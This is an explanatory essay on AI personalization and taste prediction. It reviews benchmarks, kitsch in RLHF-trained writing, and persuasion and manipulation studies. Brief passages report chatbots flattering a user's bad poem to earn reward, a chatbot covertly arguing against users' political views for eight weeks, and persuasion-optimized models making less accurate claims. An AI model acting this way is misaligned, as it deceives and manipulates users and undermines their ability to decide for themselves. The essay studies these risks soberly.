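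*LikeBench* goes further and has a language model play the user. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acts out 50 detailed personalities over ten conversations each, and scores the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including humor. GPT-5 did best, averaging 3.9. Humor fit had the lowest average of the seven qualities, at 3.4. Chatbots that remembered more about a user did not always score higher. Qwen3 recalled more facts than DeepSeek R1 but scored 2.9 to DeepSeek's 3.7. To check the scores, the researchers reviewed conversations for five of the personalities, but no real users judged replies written for themselves. A high score therefore shows only that a chatbot pleased Claude's portrayal of a user, which is weak evidence that it would please a real one, because digital twins are poor predictors of the people they copy.

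A third benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026), has a different problem. Gemini 3 Flash wrote its pairs of answers, one that met a user's particular requirements and one that deliberately ignored them. The best reward model picked the fitting answer at most 76% of the time, which Ma and colleagues present as a failure to personalize. But in the main test the models received no information about the user, so any accuracy above 50% must reflect general differences between the answers. Reviewers did rate the fitting answers as more helpful, at about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.4. But the source data contain no preference labels, as *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) notes, so they can't show which answers the users themselves preferred.

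### What averages erase and what personalization risks

Barreto and colleagues argue for personalization with an example in which 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer another. An assistant that always gives the majority's answer disappoints the same 49% every time, while one that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity disappoints everyone about half the time. In art the minority can be large, as with the 28% of raters who leaned toward abstract works.

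Maerten and colleagues add that general reward models may not even capture average taste. When they optimized images for two popular reward models, people liked the results less than the originals, and the images took on an oversaturated "AI look." The researchers attribute this to the tastes of dominant groups of raters, but optimizing too hard for any imperfect score could have had the same effect.

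Zollo and colleagues, who want more research on personalization, list filter bubbles, stereotypes, feedback loops and manipulation among its risks. Flattery is an obvious risk, because if the reward measures only what Ana likes, the assistant earns more reward by praising her bad poem. The design by Barreto and colleagues could partly address this, since it lets developers add features for agreed standards such as factual accuracy. Developers could fix the weights on those features for everyone and let the weights on style vary. But it is hard to say whether warm praise for a bad poem is a matter of style or accuracy.

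Narrowing is harder to detect from the system's own data. If Ana sees only figurative pictures, the assistant gets no evidence that she has begun to enjoy abstract ones. It could show her an abstract picture now and then, though she would dislike some of them. *LikeBench* acknowledges a related weakness in its fixed user profiles. GPT-5 tended to introduce jokes as a conversation went on and lost points with users whose profiles included a dislike of humor, though a real person might have warmed to the jokes.

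The privacy risk depends on what the learned weights reveal. In the studies described earlier, taste in funny words revealed more about who people were than taste in pictures did. Barreto and colleagues point out that a program could fit each user's weights on the user's own device. The user's choices might then never have to leave it.

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, object to developers calling such systems digital twins. In engineering, a digital twin is a model that sensors keep up to date with a physical system. A static model doesn't qualify, however exact it is. A model of Ana built from one survey doesn't qualify either, because it isn't updated when her taste changes.

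Annoni and colleagues argue that current systems satisfy none of three things the label could mean for a person. The least demanding, the "behaviourist" reading, requires only that the person would recognize the output as something they could have said. Even this standard can mislead. In the photograph study by Abe and colleagues, people felt well understood by an AI that had learned little from interviewing them. Annoni and colleagues worry most about grieving families and patients who can no longer speak for themselves. A badly chosen picture does much less harm, but the misplaced trust arises in the same way.

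### Readers enjoyed stories they considered kitsch

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) give a reason to doubt the goal assumed so far, which is to give people what they like. Following the philosopher Tomas Kulka, they describe kitsch as work that appeals to stock emotions in a competent, conventional form and adds little to how we see its subject. They argue that training almost inevitably leads language models to produce kitsch, because the models first learn to produce likely text and RLHF then rewards whatever raters enjoy.

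To test whether readers notice, researchers took ten very short stories from a competition's winning entries. GPT-4o summarized the premise of each and wrote a new story from the summary alone. Then 101 people read the stories in pairs, without knowing who had written them, and chose the kitschier one and the one they enjoyed more. They enjoyed GPT-4o's story more 67% of the time.

Each reader had first picked one of four definitions of kitsch. The table shows how often readers enjoyed GPT-4o's story more, depending on which story they found kitschier:

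| Reader's definition of kitsch | Human story kitschier | GPT-4o's story kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 50% | 64% |
| Easy to take in | 52% | 80% |
| Bad art | 91% | 29% |
| Niche taste | 64% | 72% |

In three of the four groups, readers were more likely to enjoy GPT-4o's story when they thought it was the kitschier one. Readers in the "bad art" group were less likely to enjoy it when they thought so, partly by definition, since people rarely enjoy the story they consider badly written.

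The experiment used only ten pairs and one model from 2024. It did not include a model without RLHF, so it can't show that training on human preferences made the stories kitschy. Readers also did not judge artistic value, which Klinge and colleagues believe the stories lack. But a reward model trained on these readers' choices would score GPT-4o's stories higher, whatever a critic thought of them.

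Personalization would fix only part of this. It would help readers who prefer the human stories and remove the pressure to please everyone at once, but the pressure to please immediately would remain. A reader who enjoys easy sentiment would get more of it, tuned to what makes that reader cry.

### Liking, considered approval and values

A user's liking for a story can differ from her considered approval, meaning what she endorses on reflection. Ana may enjoy a sentimental story at bedtime but regret a week later that she spent the evening on it. She may also hold broader values, such as wanting to read books that challenge her or to support living writers. The reward models described above learn from choices between two outputs, and those choices mainly record liking.

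Reflection may not always deserve priority. Klinge and colleagues cite earlier work by Ortlieb and Carbon, who hold that kitsch serves a need for security and challenging art serves a need for autonomy. On this account, people want more kitsch when they feel vulnerable, so a comforting story may be right for Ana that evening. The account also counts against a fixed profile, because an assistant that learned her taste during a bad month would keep offering her comforting stories after the month had passed.

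Developers could use the same formula to train for considered approval by asking Ana a week later which of two stories she was glad to have read. Values are harder to infer from choices because people often fail to act on them, but people can state their values.

### When is it better to ask?

Let p be the chance that the assistant's prediction is right, and q the chance that the user's own answer is right, which is below 1 because people are inconsistent. Let v be what a right choice is worth to the user compared with a wrong one, and c what it costs them to answer a question. Predicting beats asking when

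p × v > q × v − c, or p > q − c/v

Suppose an assistant can either guess which image Ana would prefer or ask her. Her answers are right 90% of the time, and the bother of answering cancels out a fifth of the value of a right choice. The assistant should then guess only if it would be right more than 70% of the time (90% minus 20%). The model of Maerten and colleagues picked the image a new user preferred 66% of the time, so with these invented but plausible figures it should ask. If the bother canceled out two fifths of the value, the threshold would fall to 50% and it should guess.

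There is also no reason to collect personal data unless it predicts a user's taste better than an impersonal guess does. A general reward model that Maerten and colleagues tested was right 64% of the time on the same task, two points less than the personalized prediction. We can't tell from the study how well asking users would have worked, because participants couldn't revise the prompts themselves.

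An assistant can apply the rule to each choice separately and ask only when its confidence is below the threshold. For this its confidence has to be accurate, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it predicts with 80% confidence. It can also ask early and reuse the answers. *FaST* (2025) fits a user's weights to their answers to a questionnaire. If n questions raise later accuracy by g, they pay for themselves after

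n × c / (g × v)

choices. Fifteen questions that each cost a fiftieth of a right choice, and that raise accuracy by two points, would pay off after 15 choices.

An assistant can easily ask Ana which of two pictures or short jokes she prefers, because she can compare them in moments. She would have to spend hours on each of two novels or films to compare them, so even a weak prediction could be useful. She can still tell the assistant that she wants nothing sad tonight, which it could not have learned from her past ratings.

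## Does predicting a person's taste make that person easier to manipulate?

A system that can predict what Ana enjoys could help her, or it could help an advertiser or a political campaign influence her. To manipulate her, it would have to predict her reactions, use those predictions to choose or make content she likes, and change what she believes or does with that content. Models predict individual reactions only weakly, but even weak predictions help when there is a lot of content to choose from, and people like content made for them somewhat more. The evidence is weakest for the last step, because personal information made AI only slightly more persuasive in the largest experiments, and no experiment described here used predicted taste in art or humor to persuade anyone.

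### When does a recommendation become manipulation?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason." A manipulator might exploit a bias or misrepresent the facts. Someone using rational persuasion, by contrast, is open about their purpose and gives people evidence they can weigh for themselves.

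By this definition, an assistant that tells Ana a joke at her request isn't manipulating her, however well it has predicted her taste. But if an insurer's chatbot tells her the same joke so that she relaxes and reads a contract less carefully, it is manipulating her, because the joke is meant to weaken her judgment about something else.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. It does process harm even when it fails, because it undermines a person's ability to decide for themselves. It does outcome harm only if it changes the person's beliefs or behavior to their disadvantage. The European Union's AI Act has a higher threshold and prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 10,101 people in three countries made decisions about policy, money and health, most of them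 after talking to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behavior, so a test for manipulation has to measure both the tactics and the changes.

The word "deliberately" is a problem because a system might bypass a person's reasoning without anyone intending it to. A video app trained to maximize viewing time might learn that Ana keeps watching when she is upset, much as training on approval can teach an assistant to flatter. The effect on Ana may be the same as if someone had intended it. One practical test is whether the influence would still affect her if she knew how it worked. She would probably still enjoy a joke picked to suit her, but she might reread the contract.

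### Why a weak prediction can still be useful

Suppose a system can show Ana any of 100 equally popular items, and its predictions correlate at 0.21 with her deviations from the item means. The digital twins in the Columbia studies were about this accurate, since they explained 4.4% of the variance in deviations and 0.21 squared is 0.044. If predictions and deviations together follow a normal distribution, the item with the highest prediction should beat a random item by

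gain = r × m(n) × s

Here r is the correlation, s is the standard deviation of Ana's deviations across items, and m(n) is how many standard deviations above average the highest of n random draws typically lies. For 100 draws, m(n) is about 2.5, so the gain is 0.21 × 2.5, or about half a standard deviation. If s is 1.5 points on a 7-point scale, Ana would rate the chosen item about 0.8 points higher than a random one.

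| Items to choose from | m(n) | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.81 |

Ana would still prefer a random item to the chosen one about 35% of the time, but a company that chooses for a million people only needs to do better than chance on average.

Real systems can break these assumptions in several ways. The correlation has to hold across the items that one person might see, so predicting the person signal doesn't help. The twins captured some item-specific differences, but in answers to survey questions, not in reactions to jokes or pictures. The correlation also has to hold for the highest predictions, but picking the top one out of thousands favors items that the model overrates. A hundred near-copies of one picture offer much less choice than a hundred different pictures. A feed also has to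 show more than one item. If it showed the ten items out of 100 with the highest predictions, the average gain would be only about 0.36 standard deviations.

The gain also shrinks when some items are more popular than others, because a system can exploit popularity without any information about Ana. Let V(M) be the variance of the item means and V(D) the variance of her deviations. If the predicted deviations are unrelated to popularity, choosing the best of n items gains

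popularity alone: m(n) × √V(M)

popularity and personal prediction: m(n) × √(V(M) + r² × V(D))

In the Jester data, V(M) is about 8% of the total variance in ratings and V(D) about 60%. With 100 such jokes, choosing by popularity would gain 0.86 standard deviations of a person's ratings. Adding the personal prediction would raise this to 0.99, an improvement of 0.13 standard deviations instead of half of one. The prediction helps most when the items are about equally popular, or too new for anyone to know their popularity.

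### People liked pictures based on their own lives

A system can also make new content for a person. Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks*, did this without a language model. They asked German speakers 20 questions about their memories, identity and interests, then looked for matching photographs online. One participant described a memorable trip that began in Helsinki, and they found a picture of a Helsinki landmark. A neural network then redrew each photograph in the style of an existing artwork, a technique called style transfer.

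Each person rated 80 pictures for aesthetic appeal. Twenty were based on their own answers and 20 on another participant's answers, in the same artistic styles. The other 40, half generated pictures and half real artworks, were the same for everyone. The 40 people in the analysis rated the pictures made for them 7 points higher on a 100-point scale than the ones made for the other participant (d = 0.27 standard deviations). By a rough conversion, a person would prefer a picture made for them to one made for someone else about 58% of the time. In the experiment by Maerten and colleagues, the corresponding figure was 54%.

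The pictures made for the viewer also scored about 6 points higher than the generic generated ones, so dislike of pictures meant for someone else does not explain most of the advantage. They scored only 1.4 points higher than real art, and that difference was not statistically significant. *In the “I” of the Beholder*, from the Association for Psychological Science, was therefore wrong to report that people preferred the personalized pictures to real artworks.

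Vessel warns in the same article that media companies could use personal relevance to generate addictive content. The experiment supports part of this concern, since a short questionnaire was enough to make pictures more appealing. But it measured how much people liked the pictures, not whether they kept looking at them or changed their minds. The researchers also asked people what mattered to them rather than predicting their ratings, and asking may be an easier way to make appealing content than modeling people's taste.

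### Predicting which messages a smoker will find helpful

A study of quit-smoking messages predicted judgments more closely related to behavior. Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, used ratings from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who wanted to quit. Each smoker had rated ten of 124 messages from 1 to 5 for the quality of the content, help in coping with an urge to smoke, and help in quitting. The digital twins were language models that used a smoker's profile and ratings of seven messages to predict that smoker's ratings of the other three.

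| Predictor | Content | Coping | Quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best digital twin | 49% | 45% | 49% |
| Best language model without the person's ratings | 39% | 34% | 33% |

The figures are the percentages of ratings predicted exactly. Two conventional programs, a logistic regression and a random forest, scored between 30% and 38%. When the researchers merged the five ratings into negative, neutral and positive, the best twins were right 75%, 66% and 70% of the time.

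None of these comparisons isolates individual taste. The conventional programs used only facts about the smoker, such as age and cigarettes per day, so they predicted the same rating for every message that person saw. The study included neither the item-mean baseline nor the person's own average rating. The twins may have learned mainly how generously each person rates. Their accuracy was about the same with one earlier rating as with seven, which fits this explanation because one rating gives some information about a person's generosity but very little about which kinds of messages they prefer.

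Han and colleagues also had the twins select the best 5 to 25 messages. People had rated these higher than randomly chosen messages, and less than half a point lower than the top-rated messages. But this test appears to measure whether the twins could find messages that smokers in general liked, which the average ratings would also show.

Everyone in the study wanted to quit smoking, so most would welcome the predictions if they did help. A tobacco company could use the same method to find the advertisement that most appeals to each smoker. In either case, people may not act on a message they rate highly, and Han and colleagues acknowledge that perceived effectiveness may not fully capture a message's effect on behavior. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change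 what they gave to charity.

### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that it does. In the study, 900 people debated social and political questions for ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that a participant moved toward the opponent's side were 81% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with these facts than when it was a person without them. When GPT-4 didn't have the facts, the odds were 22% higher, which was not statistically significant.

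The 81% combines the effect of personal information with the effect of debating an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information isolates the information's effect. The original article reported that this difference was significant, but a calculation error had affected the result. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that personal information raised the odds by 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +128% (p = 0.07), so the benefit could be large or nonexistent. Each version of GPT-4 debated only 150 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation or more.

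A much larger study puts the benefit near the bottom of that range. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways:

- They put the person's initial opinion, and their reasons for it, in the prompt.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations that included such information along with nine demographic and political facts.
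- They trained a reward model to use all of this information to pick the most persuasive reply.

On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no personalization method added more than 1 point. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and telling them to use facts and evidence added another 2.3. The methods that made models most persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An AI system can therefore mislead people effectively without any information about them.

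The same study tested the kind of selection described earlier. At each turn, a model generated at least 12 replies, and a reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for two open models but about 0.6 for commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar to offer much choice, which would correspond to a small s in the formula for the gain.

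Other experiments have had mixed results on whether tailoring helps. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no advantage for messages that GPT-4 had tailored to people's demographics. Their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) cautions that an advantage might appear with better models or methods. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that Matz and colleagues (2024) did find a benefit when ChatGPT matched messages to people's psychological profiles, including their personality traits. People found the matched messages more persuasive and were more willing to pay or donate. Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than demographics.

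Tailoring can also make an assistant less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people judged the budget for a fictional city's flood barrier, and an assistant then argued that experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same arguments with everyone, but for some people it explained them through analogies to their work, studies or hobbies. When the assistant's tone was neutral, people who got these analogies lost less confidence in the experts than people who didn't, by about 7 points out of 100. When the tone was warm, with praise and emojis, the analogies did not make the assistant less persuasive, but the warm, tailored assistant was no more persuasive than the plain one. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget changed their minds. The assistant told people it was drawing on their background, which may have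 made them suspicious, so unannounced tailoring could work differently.

These studies tailored arguments to a person's opinions, demographics, personality or background, and none used predicted taste. A joke or picture that Ana loves might work differently from a tailored argument, for instance by holding her attention.

### Covert persuasion had little effect in everyday use

Holding attention could matter because, outside experiments, a message can persuade only the people who encounter it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 Americans to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive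 conversation moved a comparison group's views by 0.36.

Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. A system that could predict what each person enjoyed might have reached more of them by putting the message in a story or video they would choose. But reaching more people would not be enough. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, yet Velez and colleagues found no sign that they were more persuaded. Brief remarks may be too weak to change minds.

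Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The study did not compare personalized with generic persuasion, so it can't show whether tailoring the remarks to each user's taste would have made them more effective or harder to notice.

Repeated use of an assistant can affect people in ways unrelated to personalization. In *Tailored to you*, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Their view of the chatbot changed mostly because of repeated use, whether or not it had information about them. Personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Without a generic chatbot for comparison, researchers could easily mistake the effects of repeated use for effects of personalization.

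### Showing a prediction can make it come true

A system can also shift someone's taste by telling them what it expects them to like. In *Selective social influence on aesthetic evaluations via natural language testimony*, Urano and Thompson (2025) asked people to write about photographs, sometimes after reading another person's comment. People who had read a comment wrote something more similar to it, both in the details they mentioned and in how positive they were. Similarity in sentiment averaged 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 4.9 for people who had seen no comment. Urano and Thompson also cite earlier experiments in which people's aesthetic judgments moved toward average ratings and expert opinions.

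They did not test predicted ratings, but a simple model shows what would happen if those had a similar pull. Suppose Ana moves a fraction a of the way from her own rating toward the prediction she sees:

new rating = (1 − a) × original rating + a × prediction

new error = (1 − a) × original error

Suppose a person would have rated a picture 6, but she first sees a prediction of 4 and moves her rating a quarter of the way toward it, to 5.5. The prediction's error falls from 2 points to 1.5, even though the model has learned nothing new about her.

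The effect on correlations can be even more misleading. Suppose the predicted deviations are random numbers with the same spread as Ana's real ones. After she has moved a quarter of the way toward each prediction, the two will correlate at

a / √(a² + (1 − a)²) = 0.25 / √(0.0625 + 0.5625) = 0.32

A model with no information about Ana would then appear to predict her taste better than one with a genuine correlation of 0.21. Showing people the average rating would similarly make the item-mean baseline look more accurate than it is, and people's tastes more alike than they are. A model trained on these ratings would reproduce the shift in its predictions. Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting each rating before showing any score. They can also measure it by showing some people a prediction that is deliberately too high or too low, then telling them so afterward.

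An honest prediction isn't manipulation by the definition above, even if it influences Ana. A shop that shows her a falsely high "match" score to sell her a picture manipulates her because it misrepresents the facts. The tactic works only if she trusts the score.

### How to test whether taste prediction adds risk

To isolate the effect of taste, an experiment would have to keep the arguments the same and vary only the content that accompanies them. For instance, a chatbot could recommend a savings plan to everyone in the same words, along with a joke and a picture. Researchers would randomly assign people to see a joke and picture chosen in one of four ways:

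- by their popularity with people in general
- by the person's own predicted taste
- by the predicted taste of a randomly chosen other person
- by the person's age, education and politics

Taste prediction would add risk if more people chose the plan after seeing content selected for their own predicted taste than after seeing any of the alternatives. Comparing it only with content selected for another person could mislead, because content meant for someone else may put people off. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals personalized for the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both studies, while correctly personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one study.

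If more people chose the plan, that would show greater influence, but not necessarily manipulation. The researchers could also test how well people understood the plan's costs, then explain how they chose the joke and picture and let everyone reconsider. If people who saw content fitted to their taste understood the costs less well than others did, or changed their minds more often after the explanation, the content probably weakened their judgment.

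The experiment would need about 16 / d² people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between them. If predicted taste added 0.05 standard deviations, which is more than the whole effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, each group would need about 6,400 people. Until someone runs such a test, withholding individual taste profiles, as Higashi did, is a reasonable precaution.
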